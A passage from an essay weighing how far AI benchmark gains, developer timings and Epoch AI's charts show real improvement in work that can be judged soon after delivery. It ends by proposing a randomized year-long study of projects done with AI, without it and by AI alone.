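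The trend seems the better guide for work that a client or manager can judge soon after receiving it. Tests of such work are imperfect, but AI has improved quickly on several of them at once, and the developers' times and Epoch AI's charts show some of the gains reaching actual use. Neither side has much evidence about work whose quality takes months to judge, because few people have measured it. A higher score on another short test would add little. A much better way to decide between the two readings would be to assign real projects at random to people with AI, people without it and AI alone, and follow the results for a year.
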